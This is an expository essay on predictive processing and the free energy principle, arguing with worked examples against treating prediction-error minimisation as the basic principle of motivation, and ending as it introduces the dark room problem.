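# Do evolved agents minimise prediction error? The case against treating it as the basic principle of motivation

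## What does it mean to say that an agent minimises prediction error?

Predictive processing is a theory, developed by neuroscientists and philosophers of mind, on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and corrects itself using the difference between the prediction and the actual input, called the prediction error. The theory is fairly easy to accept as an account of seeing and hearing. It becomes more controversial when its proponents extend it to motivation and treat hunger and ambition as ways of keeping prediction error low. Some extend it to everything the brain does. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, for example, writes in *The self-evidencing brain* that "prediction error minimization is the only principle for the activity of the brain", and he identifies this view with the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Critics think the extension gets animals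 wrong, and that a drive towards accurate prediction can't determine what a creature wants.

In a 2019 exchange on the web forum LessWrong, Gordon Worley proposed that human values rest on minimising prediction error. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, disagreed under the heading "Evolved Agents Probably Don't Minimize Prediction Error".

Worley pictured the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each a bit like a thermostat. Each system compares its input with a set point and sends a signal up the hierarchy. The signal is positive when the error is small, negative when it is large, and neutral when there is too little information to tell. "Good" and "bad" are our words for how these signals feel. On this view, familiar things feel good because they are easy to predict, unpredictable people seem creepy, and desire is the feeling of noticing a large error and acting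 to reduce it.

He had reasons for this. Comparing an input with a set point is about the least that a control system can do while still responding to its input, so if one is looking for the origin of valence (the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience), that is a natural place to start. The picture also fitted his experience. Buddhist psychology holds that a positive, negative or neutral tone attaches to every sensation as soon as it occurs, and in meditation Worley had observed something similar. Then there was a practical attraction, since he wanted an account of human values precise enough to use in aligning AI systems with them. The main alternative he had in view infers people's values from their behaviour, which means guessing at inner states from a long way off. If values are error signals in neurons, one could in principle go and measure them. (Others have had much the same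 thought. Beren Millidge, in *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022), was replying to Ratoff, who held that people have their goals in the form of prediction errors to minimise, and that engineers will probably build general AI that way too.)

Demski liked the ambition to unify prediction with the rest of cognition, but thought that the theory predicted the wrong behaviour. Engineers who train agents by reward have often found it useful to give them extra reward for reaching unpredictable states, and evolution might well have done the same. Worley replied that he had meant something narrower. On his view, many of the brain's "predictions" are set points that evolution put there and the organism can't revise, so it can reduce the error only by changing the world. He also admitted that he often used "prediction" and "set point" interchangeably. By then it was no longer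 obvious that he and Demski were arguing about the same claim.

### Error, surprisal and free energy

A prediction error is the difference between the input an agent receives and the input it expected. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) gives it as ε = o − g(μ), where o is the observation, μ is the agent's current belief about the world, and g turns that belief into the input the agent would expect if the belief were true. Someone who believes a room is at 20 degrees and reads 23 on the thermometer has a prediction error of three degrees.

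How much a three-degree error matters depends on the thermometer. If its readings usually vary by that much, the error provides little information. Models in this family therefore weight each error by its precision, which is the inverse of the variance. A thermometer with a variance of 9 has a precision of 1/9 and one with a variance of 1 has a precision of 1, so the same three-degree error gets nine times as much weight when it comes from the second thermometer. Hohwy identifies attention with this weighting.

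To predict anything, the brain needs a generative model. This has two parts: a prior p(s), the probability of each hidden state of the world, and a likelihood p(o|s), the probability of each observation given that state. As the psychologist Samuel Gershman points out in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019), the claim is only that the brain computes as if it had such a model.

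The surprisal of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that a model assigns to o. An observation with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprisal of about 4.6. Surprisal is different from the feeling of surprise. Hohwy's *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind* (2015) gives the example of a fish out of water, whose sensory input is wildly improbable for a fish, whether or not the fish feels surprised. The same input is unremarkable for a human being, because surprisal is always relative to a model. In the comments on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018), Eli Sennesh, a doctoral student who worked with these models, warned that the whole theory fails if one takes "surprise" to mean how rare an input actually is, rather than how improbable the agent's model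 makes it.

Computing a surprisal exactly means adding up over every state that the world might be in, which is usually hopeless. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers get round this with a quantity that they can compute, the variational free energy:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state, and E_q is an average weighted by that belief. The joint probability p(o,s) is the prior times the likelihood. Bayes' rule gives the belief p(s|o), and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(s) is from it. The divergence is zero when the two beliefs agree and positive otherwise, so F is an upper bound on surprisal. It equals the surprisal only when the agent's belief exactly matches the one Bayes' rule gives under the agent's model.

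Suppose a woman lying in bed hears drumming on the roof. Her model gives rain a probability of 0.2, and gives drumming a probability of 0.9 if it is raining and 0.1 if it is dry, since squirrels can also make the sound. The overall probability of drumming is then 0.26, and its surprisal is 1.35. If she still gives rain a probability of 0.2 after hearing the drumming, her free energy is 1.86. If she follows Bayes' rule and raises the probability to 0.69, her free energy falls to 1.35, and no further change in her belief can lower it.

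Acting might lower surprisal. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) explains that surprisal stays constant in perception, because the observations have already come in, but an agent that acts can influence which observations it gets. Suppose the woman had put in earplugs before lying down, and her model takes no account of earplugs. She hears silence, to which her model gives a probability of 0.74. After she updates, her free energy is 0.30 and she is 97% sure that it is dry, although it is still raining.

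A better model would include the earplugs, of course. In that case silence is practically certain, her surprisal is close to zero, and she learns nothing about the weather. Nothing in the formula counts against this. (The well-known objection that an agent of this kind ought to shut itself in a dark room starts from here.)

Free energy and prediction error are different quantities, although Hohwy describes free energy as the sum of prediction error. Minimising one amounts to minimising the other only under extra assumptions. If the model's prediction is Gaussian, with mean g(μ) and precision Π, then the surprisal of an observation given μ is ½Πε², where ε is the prediction error, plus a term that doesn't depend on ε. Lowering free energy then amounts to reducing precision-weighted squared errors. The full neural account, in which predictions travel down the cortex and errors travel up, needs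 further assumptions. Gershman lists a hierarchical model, beliefs that split into independent Gaussian parts, a quadratic approximation to the free energy, and minimisation by gradient descent. Someone who rejects one of these can still say that the brain minimises free energy, but may no longer be entitled to say that it minimises prediction error.

### Reward and its own kind of error

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, has a different starting point. After each step the agent receives a reward, which is simply a number, and over time it learns to act so as to increase the long-run sum

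r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a little below one, so that later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the sum that the agent can expect from that state onwards. Where the reward comes from is a separate question. In a machine the designer chooses it, and in an animal one has to suppose that evolution built something that plays the part.

This field has a prediction error too, and the overlap in names has done some damage. A reward-prediction error is

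δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

that is, the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new state s′, minus the value that the agent had assigned to the old state s. It is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. A monkey that expects a sip of apple juice, and gets an equally welcome sip of orange juice, has a sensory prediction error and no reward-prediction error. The agent also does something different with it. It uses δ to correct its estimates of value, while choosing its actions for the sake of reward. An agent that acted so as to keep δ small could expect nothing, get nothing, and be doing perfectly well by its own standard.

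Gershman's *Subjective functions* (2025) studies agents that select their goals by expected reward prediction error, so his proposal is not related to Worley's. From here on, "prediction error" on its own means sensory prediction error.

### Four claims, one slogan

"The brain minimises prediction error" can mean at least four things, and most of them can be true while the others are false.

It can mean that the brain perceives and learns by predicting its input and revising its model when the prediction fails. This claim about perception is the best supported of the four, and critics of the grander theory mostly accept it. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Steven Byrnes gives the example of watching a ball fall without bouncing, and expecting the same the next time he sees it fall. He thinks the cortex and thalamus together work this way, and that neuroscientists far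 from Friston's circle agree. Demski believes it too. The claim is also less distinctive than it sounds. Gershman shows that if an agent only observes, and its beliefs can take any form, minimising free energy is the same as Bayesian inference, so evidence for one is evidence for the other.

To say that an agent minimises prediction error can be to make a claim about movement. On the orthodox account, the brain computes motor commands and sends them to the muscles. On Hohwy's account, it sends predictions of what the limbs are about to feel, and the reflexes fulfil them. When a hand is at rest, the hypothesis that it is still is true, and the hypothesis that it is moving towards a cup is false. If the brain gives low precision to the evidence that the hand is still, it can adopt the false hypothesis, and the reflexes then move the hand until that hypothesis is true. Byrnes partly agrees,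 since he thinks that one's own actions are part of the cortex's generative model, and that someone about to stand up predicts that the chair is about to shift. But even if the whole account is correct, it explains how the hand gets to the cup, not why the brain adopted a hypothesis about the cup rather than the telephone beside it.

Prediction error can be the basic principle of motivation only if something like the claim about planning is true. On this claim, the agent compares courses of action by how much error, surprisal or free energy it can expect from each, and takes the one with the least. *VJEPA* (2026) correctly distinguishes planning from perception when it summarises this family of models. Perception minimises current free energy, while the choice of action minimises expected free energy over imagined futures. Expected free energy is a technical score, and in practice modellers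 build the agent's preferences into it.

The last and broadest claim is about persistence, and it is the free energy principle proper. In Friston's version, as *Desires and Motivation* (2020) reports it, any self-organising system at equilibrium with its environment must minimise its free energy. Elsewhere Friston has called a policy of minimising surprise "a necessary condition for an agent to exist". The reasoning is that living things are found in a narrow range of states, fish in water and people mostly out of it, and something must keep them there. Hohwy concedes that this much is "fairly trivial".

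Even if everything that survives minimises surprisal, it doesn't follow that survivors want low surprisal or plan to achieve it. Byrnes has a good test for inferences of this sort. The principle applies to anything that keeps itself in one piece, so if one can imagine a very simple thing that keeps itself in one piece and doesn't do X, the principle doesn't imply that organisms do X. A thermostat wired to a heater keeps a room at a steady temperature, and one can describe it as "predicting" that temperature and making the prediction come true, but it has no model of the future and compares no plans. The claim that organisms plan to minimise surprisal therefore needs separate evidence.

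The evidence about perception also doesn't carry over to action. When a prediction fails, the input that arrived is what should have been predicted, but when an action fails, the animal doesn't find out what would have happened if it had gone left instead. Byrnes concludes that fitting predictions to the world and fitting the world to predictions need at least partly different algorithms, even though one equation can cover both. Demski made a similar argument that correcting each prediction as it fails gives a system no reason to arrange its future so that later predictions will be easy. This seems right, but it doesn't show that brains lack an algorithm for fitting the world to predictions. It shows only that finding the first kind of algorithm is no evidence of the second.

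### Acting on optimistic beliefs

A year before Worley's proposal, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two procedures that people describe in the same words. His comments under Alexander's essay are probably the most useful part of the discussion there for understanding what this dispute is about.

In what Christiano called algorithm A, the agent first translates its preferences into "optimistic beliefs", then adjusts all its beliefs to reduce prediction error, and then acts as it believes it will act. For example, a thirsty person believes that she will soon be drinking, infers that she must be about to walk to the kitchen, and walks there. Christiano concluded that this amounts to forming accurate beliefs and separately acting to get what one wants, and that describing it as prediction is an implementation detail.

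In algorithm B, the agent makes plans to change its future observations so that its prediction error will be low. It might read a textbook so that fewer things surprise it, or lock itself in a dark room. Christiano thought Friston intended this version, but was sceptical of it, partly because of how he had seen people behave. He warned that evidence for the first algorithm shouldn't count as evidence for this one.

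The translation in algorithm A gives each possible world w a probability that grows with its utility U, according to the rule P(w) ∝ exp(U(w)). Someone who mildly wants paperclips (AI researchers' stock example of an arbitrary goal) treats each extra paperclip as making a world 10% more probable, and someone who badly wants them treats it as making the world twice as probable. This translation works for any ordinary set of preferences.

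A commenter, vV_Vv, pointed out that the agent's behaviour depends on how it uses the probabilities. Suppose one world is better than another by a thousandth of a unit, so the rule gives them almost equal probabilities. One action leads to the better world 99% of the time and another leads to it 50% of the time. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the first action, but an agent that tries to match its outcomes to the probabilities takes the second, because it "believes" in a nearly even split. Christiano agreed that the simple formula favours actions that scatter their outcomes, and that one has to specify how strongly the preferences affect behaviour. So algorithm A is equivalent to ordinary goal-seeking only if one sets it up with some care.

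One of Friston's own demonstrations, in which a simulated car has to get up a hill, has the same structure. As Sennesh describes it, Friston first exposed the car to an environment that taught it where to go, with only its perception switched on. He then stopped it from updating its perceptual beliefs, so it could reduce free energy only by acting, and the car climbed. Sennesh called this "downright cheating", which is a bit harsh, since the simulation does show that fixed expectations can drive movement. But the car climbs because it was trained to expect to be at the top, and it would have sought the bottom if it had been trained to expect that.

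Worley's fixed set points put him much closer to algorithm A than his original slogan suggested, and Demski then asked how minimising the error from a fixed set point differs from pursuing any goal. If it doesn't differ, the set points explain what the agent values, and minimising prediction error is only the means of reaching them. If low error is itself the agent's goal, the theory makes a substantive claim, the planning claim, which can be tested against evidence from animals, people and learning machines.

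## Can a prediction do the work of a desire?

Some proponents accept that set points explain what an animal values, because they think a desire is a special kind of prediction. On this view, a thirsty animal predicts that its body will have enough water, and keeps predicting this even when its senses indicate otherwise. Because it doesn't revise the prediction, it can remove the error only by drinking. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum call this the optimistic version of predictive processing in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. Such an animal is optimistic in that it expects both to have a full stomach and to live somewhere it can find food.

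The view conflicts with a tradition going back to David Hume, which holds that beliefs and desires are different kinds of mental state and that no belief moves anyone to act without a desire. Colin Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, argued that purely predictive models have serious trouble explaining motivation. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, illustrate the trouble with a starving creature that cares only about prediction error. It could reduce its error by no longer predicting that it eats when it is hungry. It would die, but nothing in the drive to reduce error rules this strategy out. Optimistic predictions are meant to rule it out, because the creature can't drop them.

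### How a prediction could move a body

The theory is most concrete about muscles. A reflex arc runs from sensors in a muscle to motor neurons in the spinal cord and back to the muscle. When stretched, the muscle contracts until it reaches an equilibrium point. According to *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, the brain sets that point by predicting how the limb will feel. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* similarly treats the output of the primary motor cortex as predictions about the state of joints and muscles. To raise an arm, then, the brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm, the spinal cord registers a mismatch, and the muscles contract until the mismatch is gone. The scheme can also cover the inside of the body, with shivering and sweating in place of the stretch reflex.

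The philosopher Miller Tate built a general theory of motivation on this mechanism. A motive has to start an action, shape it, and keep it on course, and Miller Tate argues that a single unrevisable prediction can do all three. Someone who intends to pick up her coffee cup predicts that the cup will be in her hand, with so much precision that no realistic evidence would overturn the prediction. While the prediction lasts, she must at least try to pick up the cup, because she can't remove the error any other way.

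Shaping the movement looks harder, because the body has about 600 muscles, and even if each could only be on or off, there would be 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations. On Miller Tate's account, the prediction about the cup produces precise predictions, lower in the hierarchy, of how the arm will feel at each moment. Because different movements feel different, these predictions specify the movement. Miller Tate concedes that this doesn't make the underlying problem any smaller. The brain still needs a model good enough to predict the right feelings, but it can learn one over years of practice instead of solving the problem afresh before every reach.

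To keep the movement on course, the brain also predicts the cup's position and width, and gives these predictions low precision so that vision can easily correct them. If somebody nudges the cup, the predicted position changes, the predicted feeling of the arm changes with it, and the hand follows.

Andy Clark, one of the best-known advocates of predictive processing, gave the view its most general statement in *Beyond desire?* (2019). He holds that a single construct serves as both belief and desire. Desires are "webs of prior 'beliefs'" that shape the brain's predictions, and some of those predictions can bring about action. What a person wants changes from hour to hour because the precision of these predictions changes. As she gets hungrier, the prediction that she will eat gains precision until it drives her to the kitchen, while other predictions stay in the background. Clark thinks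 this explains why some possibilities move us and others don't at least as well as theories that represent probability and utility separately. That seems fair as far as it goes, since those theories also have to explain where utilities come from.

Kiverstein and colleagues think Clark doesn't explain why precise predictions motivate, since an agent might hold a prediction with great precision and still not be moved by it. Their explanation is affect, meaning a standing concern for one's own existence and not just passing moods. They start from "first priors", other researchers' term for predictions about bodily conditions that a person must maintain to live, such as a core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5 degrees. Because this temperature is normally so stable, any departure from it automatically gets high precision and dominates what the person perceives and does. The person feels such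 departures as good or bad, and those feelings help set the precision of everything else.

Bodily needs can't account for rock climbing or a career, so Kiverstein and colleagues extend the first priors to habits and skills. A person who always has coffee in the morning maintains that habit somewhat as she maintains her temperature. This makes the theory much more realistic, but it also makes it harder to explain why anyone would try to break a habit. In the theory, a smoker's habit includes a prediction that he will smoke again. If he wants to stop, the theory needs another first prior, perhaps about the sort of person he is, that outweighs a prediction confirmed by twenty years of smoking.

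### What a strong drive does to a belief

A cold body makes the mechanism easy to work through. Suppose a woman's brain predicts a core temperature of 37 degrees and her senses register 35. Let μ be her belief about her temperature and o the sensed temperature, and let Π_p and Π_s be the precisions of the prediction and the sensation. Leaving out constants, her free energy is

F = ½Π_p(μ − 37)² + ½Π_s(o − μ)²

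and the belief that minimises it is an average weighted by precision:

μ = (37Π_p + oΠ_s) / (Π_p + Π_s)

With equal precisions, she settles on 36 degrees. If the prediction has a precision of 9 and the sensation a precision of 1, she settles on 36.8. If her senses are right, strengthening the drive has made her belief less accurate, since she is now wrong by 1.8 degrees instead of 1. The temperature she believes she has is also within the healthy range that Kiverstein and colleagues give.

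The formula also gives the strength of the pull towards getting warmer. This is the rate at which free energy falls as the sensed temperature rises, Π_s(μ − o).

| Precision of the prediction | Precision of the sensation | Belief (°C) | Pull towards warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 36.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 36.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 1/9 | 36.8 | 0.2 |

Once shivering has brought her back to 37 degrees, both errors vanish and her belief is accurate again. Until then, whether a stronger drive makes her belief less accurate depends on how she gets it. Her belief depends only on the ratio of the two precisions, so raising both by the same factor strengthens the drive without making her belief any less accurate.

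In this example the 37 degrees is fixed by stipulation, but a brain can revise a prediction about a limb. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (Brown, Adams and colleagues, 2013) describes the same conflict as Hohwy's example of the hand and cup: unless the brain discounts the sensory evidence that the limb is still, it will revise its prediction instead of moving. Proponents call this lowering of sensory precision during action "sensory attenuation".

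The last row of the table suggests a difficulty, since giving the senses less weight weakens the pull even though the belief is just as wrong. *A Duet for one* addresses this by giving the error two weights, with high precision for the error that drives the muscles and low precision for the error that travels up the nervous system to correct the brain's beliefs. The arm then moves vigorously, while the signal that it hasn't moved yet has little effect on those beliefs.

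Some independent evidence supports attenuation. People feel a touch less intensely when they produce it themselves, and if they try to match a push on the finger by pressing with their own hand, they press too hard. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* reproduces this illusion in a simulation. When the simulated agent fails to attenuate its senses and compensates with overconfident prior beliefs, the illusion disappears, but the agent now infers that some outside force is pushing against it. The paper connects this with delusions about who controls one's actions. This is an impressive result for a theory of movement, but the illusion isn't good evidence that motor commands are predictions. Self-produced touch would also feel weaker if the brain sent ordinary commands, predicted their effects and subtracted them from what it feels.

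Attenuation can also help the theory explain waiting. If every optimistic prediction set off a movement at once, nobody could want lunch at eleven and eat it at one. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) suggests that an animal can hold an action back by not attenuating its senses. He treats action as the default for living things, so a theory has to explain how some of them came to delay it. Bacteria can't delay action because their receptors connect directly to the molecular motor that moves them, but a honeybee will watch another bee's dance to the end before flying to the food that the dance indicates.

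The problems with attenuation are more obvious during an action than before it. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press point out that people can perceive their own actions while performing them. If something unexpectedly disturbs a reach, they correct it mid-movement. This is odd if the brain has to suspend perception of a movement until it is over.

Miller Tate's division between the senses is a good reply to this. The brain can turn down the feeling of the arm and turn up the sight of the cup, which fits research on athletes who choke under pressure, much of which blames too much attention to one's own body. The reply is less convincing for a reach in the dark, where someone who knocks her wrist on a shelf can notice it only through the sense that is supposedly turned down. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an agent who ignores bodily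 sensations will miss those caused by something outside the body.

### Expecting without wanting

An old distinction between beliefs and desires underlies this disagreement. Philosophers say the two have opposite directions of fit. If I believe there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, I should change the belief, but if I want milk to be there, I should go to the shop. Clark and Friston, writing with Sander Van de Cruys, claim that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

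Yon and colleagues think that predictions can't do the work of desires at every level of the brain. A single state can't represent both where someone's hand is and where she wants it to go. To drive the hand as a desire does, the state needs so much precision that it becomes insensitive to evidence and so doesn't work as a belief. With little enough precision to work as a belief, it won't drive the hand.

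Proponents can accept that there are two directions of fit. As Junker and colleagues observe, a "belief" in these models is only a probability distribution, and the rest of the system determines whether it changes to fit the world or gets the world changed to fit it. The prediction that one's stomach is full could work as a belief after breakfast and as a desire by noon. This answers the objection that predictions are the wrong sort of thing to motivate anyone. But a hungry person who predicts that her stomach is full still has to know that it is empty, so her brain must have at least two states about her stomach and treat them differently. Yon and colleagues would accept this. They allow that some levels of the hierarchy may not separate belief from desire, and object only to the claim that none of them do.

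Yon and colleagues also appeal to psychiatry. Some people with drug addictions feel compelled to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. In both cases, the strength of the urge doesn't match what the person expects from the action. This seems less damaging than Yon and colleagues suppose, because a predictive theorist can say that the addict makes two predictions about different things. He predicts with great precision that he will take the drug, and he also predicts that he won't enjoy it. Krupnik describes something similar, a habit that persists after the desire that started it has gone, because the person so confidently predicts it.

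But many addicts also want to stop, and expect to fail. *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (Sun and Firestone) discusses predictions of this kind. Suppose you are going out for the evening and predict that you will drink too much. You leave most of your cash at home and ask your friends to keep an eye on you. This is easy to explain if you believe that you will drink too much and desire not to. But if a prediction motivates people to fulfil it, yours ought to make you drink more, and your friends, who now share it, ought to encourage you. Likewise, nobody tries to cause a stock-market crash because they have forecast one, and people who expect their candidate to lose don't canvass for her opponent.

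Sun and Firestone consider two replies. Perhaps you don't predict that you will drink too much, and only think you do. But then people would be extraordinarily ignorant of their own predictions. Or perhaps you predict that *either* you will drink too much *or* you will take steps to prevent it. This might explain the evening out, but not the stock market, where most people who fear a crash can't prevent one and don't try.

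A better reply is that only predictions with very high precision are self-fulfilling. From past evenings, you forecast with moderate confidence that you will get drunk, but you also predict that you will get home sober, and you hold that prediction regardless of the evidence. So you act on the second prediction. I think most proponents would say something like this, and it gets the behaviour right. However, it commits them to a mind with a forecast that follows the evidence and a contrary prediction that ignores the evidence and guides action. The Humean can reasonably ask whether these differ from a belief and a desire in anything but name.

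Krupnik offers a more ambitious defence. He puts a "raw desire" at the top of the hierarchy and defines it as a conscious expectation that one will feel better. A person's particular wants derive from it. On his account, a wish for a piece of candy is ultimately a prediction about oneself, not about the candy. He thinks this helps with Klein's problem of how a brain with dozens of goals at once could rank them by prediction alone, since the feeling expected from each goal would provide a common scale.

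In Krupnik's own example, a hungry man finds the fridge empty and decides to wait until lunch, expecting to feel worse for a few hours. Because Krupnik treats predicting and desiring as the same thing, he describes the man as desiring a temporary drop in how he feels. Most people would say that the man expects the drop and puts up with it. Krupnik accepts similar consequences elsewhere, saying that people with disorders of mood and motivation in some sense desire them, despite the suffering. A theorist can define "desire" this way, but then still needs a word for what a depressed patient has in mind when she asks to be rid of her depression.

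Sun and Firestone make a further objection, that the word "optimistic" smuggles desires back in. To be optimistic is to predict that what you want will happen, so an ascetic's optimistic prediction is a day of solitary meditation and someone else's is a feast with friends. As an objection to the mechanism, this is too quick. One can pick out the optimistic predictions by what they do, as the ones that resist revision and produce action, without mentioning what anybody wants. It works much better as an objection to the explanation. If the theorist finds out which predictions resist revision by first finding out what the ascetic wants, the theory hasn't told us why she wants it. (Whether hunger and thirst can at least get an agent out of a dark room is a separate matter.)

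### Bad water and rustling grass

Unrevisable predictions are also a problem for an animal that has to learn. Klein sets out the difficulty in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), and Junker and colleagues illustrate it with an example. Suppose an agent acts on the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". To make the agent drink, the prediction has to survive contrary evidence, such as a long day of thirst without a drink, which would count against it on an ordinary Bayesian account. But if the agent then learns that the water is contaminated, it ought to stop acting on the prediction, and explaining that change requires the prediction to be revisable.

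One could add the exception to the prediction, as in "when I am thirsty, I drink water, unless it is contaminated". But the animal also shouldn't drink if a crocodile is lying next to the water or if the water belongs to a larger animal, and it can't be born with a list of every such case. In the simpler Humean account, the agent keeps its beliefs about thirst and lowers the value it puts on this water.

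Clark's appeal to precision suggests an answer. When the agent hears about the contamination, its prediction about drinking could stay in place but lose precision. But something must then lower the precision for the right reason, and the news makes a thirsty animal less likely to drink only if the animal already cares about being poisoned.

A more promising answer is that Klein holds the wrong prediction fixed. The agent might instead hold "my body is hydrated and healthy" fixed and treat "I drink this water" as an ordinary belief about how that will come about. When it learns that the water would make it ill, it infers from the fixed prediction that it will drink something else. This is Christiano's algorithm A again, and it seems to work when the agent learns about means to an end. It doesn't help when the ends themselves change, as when someone comes to love an opera that bored her at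 twenty. Unless every new love is a means to something she was born predicting, some of the fixed predictions must be learned, and the theory then needs a rule for learning them that isn't just a rule for making predictions more accurate.

Ransom and colleagues argued in 2020 that unlikely dangers pose a related problem. An animal hears the grass rustle. It is probably the wind, but it might be a lion. If the animal's brain settles on the most probable hypothesis, wind, then sooner or later a lion will eat the animal. Under standard decision theory, the probability of each hypothesis is weighted by what is at stake, so the animal should run.

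A defender can reply that a Bayesian brain keeps the whole range of hypotheses instead of picking a winner. Suppose the chance of a lion is 5%, that running is certain to save the animal, and that running adds 1 unit of surprisal because the animal doesn't usually run. If being eaten has a surprisal of 1,000, staying put adds about 50 units on average, and the animal runs. But a surprisal of 1,000 corresponds to a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and lions are not that rare. If the animal's model puts the chance of being eaten at an honest 1 in 10,000, the surprisal is 9.2, staying put adds only 0.46 on average, and the animal stays where it is. To get the right behaviour, the modeller has to choose the probability to match how bad the outcome is. (Later models do this openly, with a separate distribution for the agent's preferences.)

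Kiverstein and colleagues could answer that a rustle gets extra precision because it matters to the animal. I think this reveals an ambiguity throughout the account. Precision is officially a measure of how reliable a signal is, but here it stands for urgency. An evening breeze doesn't become a more reliable sign of lions because lions are dangerous. Importance and reliability happen to coincide for core body temperature, which matters a great deal and hardly varies, so an animal could learn to predict it precisely just by tracking it. Demski's examples are sex and sugar, which also matter to animals, but many animals get far less of either than would satisfy them. A predictor that learned from experience would therefore learn to expect little. If the set point stays high anyway, evolution must have put it there because it helped animals to reproduce, and Demski finds it a strain to call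 the result a prediction.

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, also worries that error signals could be too slow. If one level of the brain passes only its errors to the next, a one-bit signal (right or wrong) leaves the brain guessing, like a parent trying to work out what a toddler wants for tea. Reaching the answer can take many rounds, and there isn't time for that when a lion is approaching. A signal rich enough to identify the answer at once uses as much bandwidth as sending the answer itself. This is an argument against errors being the only signal in the brain, not against optimistic predictions as such. Klein accepts that error correction works well in particular places, including the control of movement, where the theory started.

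### From a fixed prediction to the right action

Even if the right predictions are fixed at the right strength, something has to turn them into behaviour. Demski doubted that a predictive system would do this by itself. Suppose one part of a network is frozen while the other parts each learn to predict their own input. The parts that receive the frozen output learn to ignore it, because it carries no information. The parts that have to predict the frozen output can do so very easily. No part of the network begins to plan how to make the frozen value come true. Demski thought this would require adding a part that learns by reinforcement, with the frozen part's error as its negative reward.

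In movement, the spinal cord lets a prediction produce action as a desire would. Its reflex arcs are wired to pull the limb towards the predicted posture, rather than to ignore the prediction because it is inaccurate. But no reflex takes a thirsty animal to a river on the other side of a hill.

Two commenters on the LessWrong exchange tried to fill the gap. One pointed out that predictions can come in long sequences. Someone who thinks a crowd is about to sing "Happy Birthday" directly predicts the next moment and implicitly predicts the next thirty seconds, so an error now can bear on much more than the next moment. Similarly, an animal that has often walked to the river might predict the entire walk and carry it out step by step. That could explain how it follows a familiar route, but not how it found the river the first time. The other commenter suggested that older systems, such as those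 that signal hunger, monitor the brain's *plans* as well as its current state, and inject an error when a plan would harm the interest they protect. This would give an animal foresight, but systems that penalise plans for their bad consequences function much like a reward signal.

Byrnes thinks the gap exists because two learning problems have been treated as one. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he classes correcting predictions as supervised learning, because the input that arrives is the right answer, and the brain can use it to adjust every part of the model that contributed to the mistake. Choosing actions is reinforcement learning, because an animal that turns left and finds no water learns only that turning left went badly.

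Byrnes admits that the boundary isn't entirely sharp. Many reinforcement-learning systems have two parts, a critic that estimates how well things are going and an actor that chooses what to do. The critic learns from an error, so one can call its learning supervised. The actor has no such error to learn from and must balance trying new things against repeating what has worked. In the brain, Byrnes places the critic mainly around the striatum, a structure below the cortex, and the model of the world mainly in the cortex.

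Byrnes uses a thermostat to show what he thinks people lose by calling everything prediction. A metal coil moves as the room cools and switches on a heater when it passes a certain point. Anyone who thinks of the device as a feedback controller can quickly work out what happens if the coil sticks a little, if two thermostats share a heater that comes on only when both signal for it, or if the heater can start only once an hour. Byrnes bets that someone who thinks of it as "predicting" a constant temperature would struggle, and he has designed complicated control systems without ever needing the idea. He also contrasts the thermostat with a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. The computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a later signal, and the thermostat does not. Using one word for both obscures what is special about a brain that can look ahead.

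A commenter parodied the essay by making the same complaints about Hamiltonian mechanics, a general reformulation of physics that is also an unnatural way to think about simple systems, but that physicists would be foolish to give up. Byrnes answered that physicists who tried to avoid Hamiltonian mechanics would keep running into it in practical problems, whereas he had yet to see a specific claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to discuss in terms of free energy.

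The lizard is a harder case than the thermostat, because it has to learn. Byrnes imagines a cold-blooded lizard that goes to warm places when it feels cold and to cool places when it feels hot. Suppose its brain runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the reward is the outside temperature when the lizard is cold, and minus the outside temperature when it is hot. One could also say that the lizard "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction true. Both descriptions fit the lizard's behaviour once it has learned where to go. But the prediction specifies only the temperature at which the lizard ends up, whereas the reinforcement-learning algorithm includes a procedure for learning which rocks are warm enough to be worth the walk.

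Proponents have a reply, which Miller Tate's concession about practice points towards. A lizard with a good model of its surroundings doesn't need to see what would have happened if it had gone left, because it can work that out from the model. It learns the model in the supervised way, from what it sees and feels, and then infers from "I will be warm" that it must be on its way to the flat rock by the stream. This seems right for a lizard that already knows about the rock. But to discover the rock, it first has to search places that it has no particular reason to expect will be warm, and it can't work out which of them to try from the prediction that it will be warm.

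## Why would an agent that avoids surprise leave a dark room?

The lizard's fixed prediction that it will be warm gives it a reason to move. An agent with no fixed predictions, whose only aim is low prediction error, seems to have no such reason. A dark, silent, empty room is about as predictable as anywhere on earth, so this agent should find one and stay there. People and other animals mostly don't, and the difficulty of explaining why is called the dark room problem.

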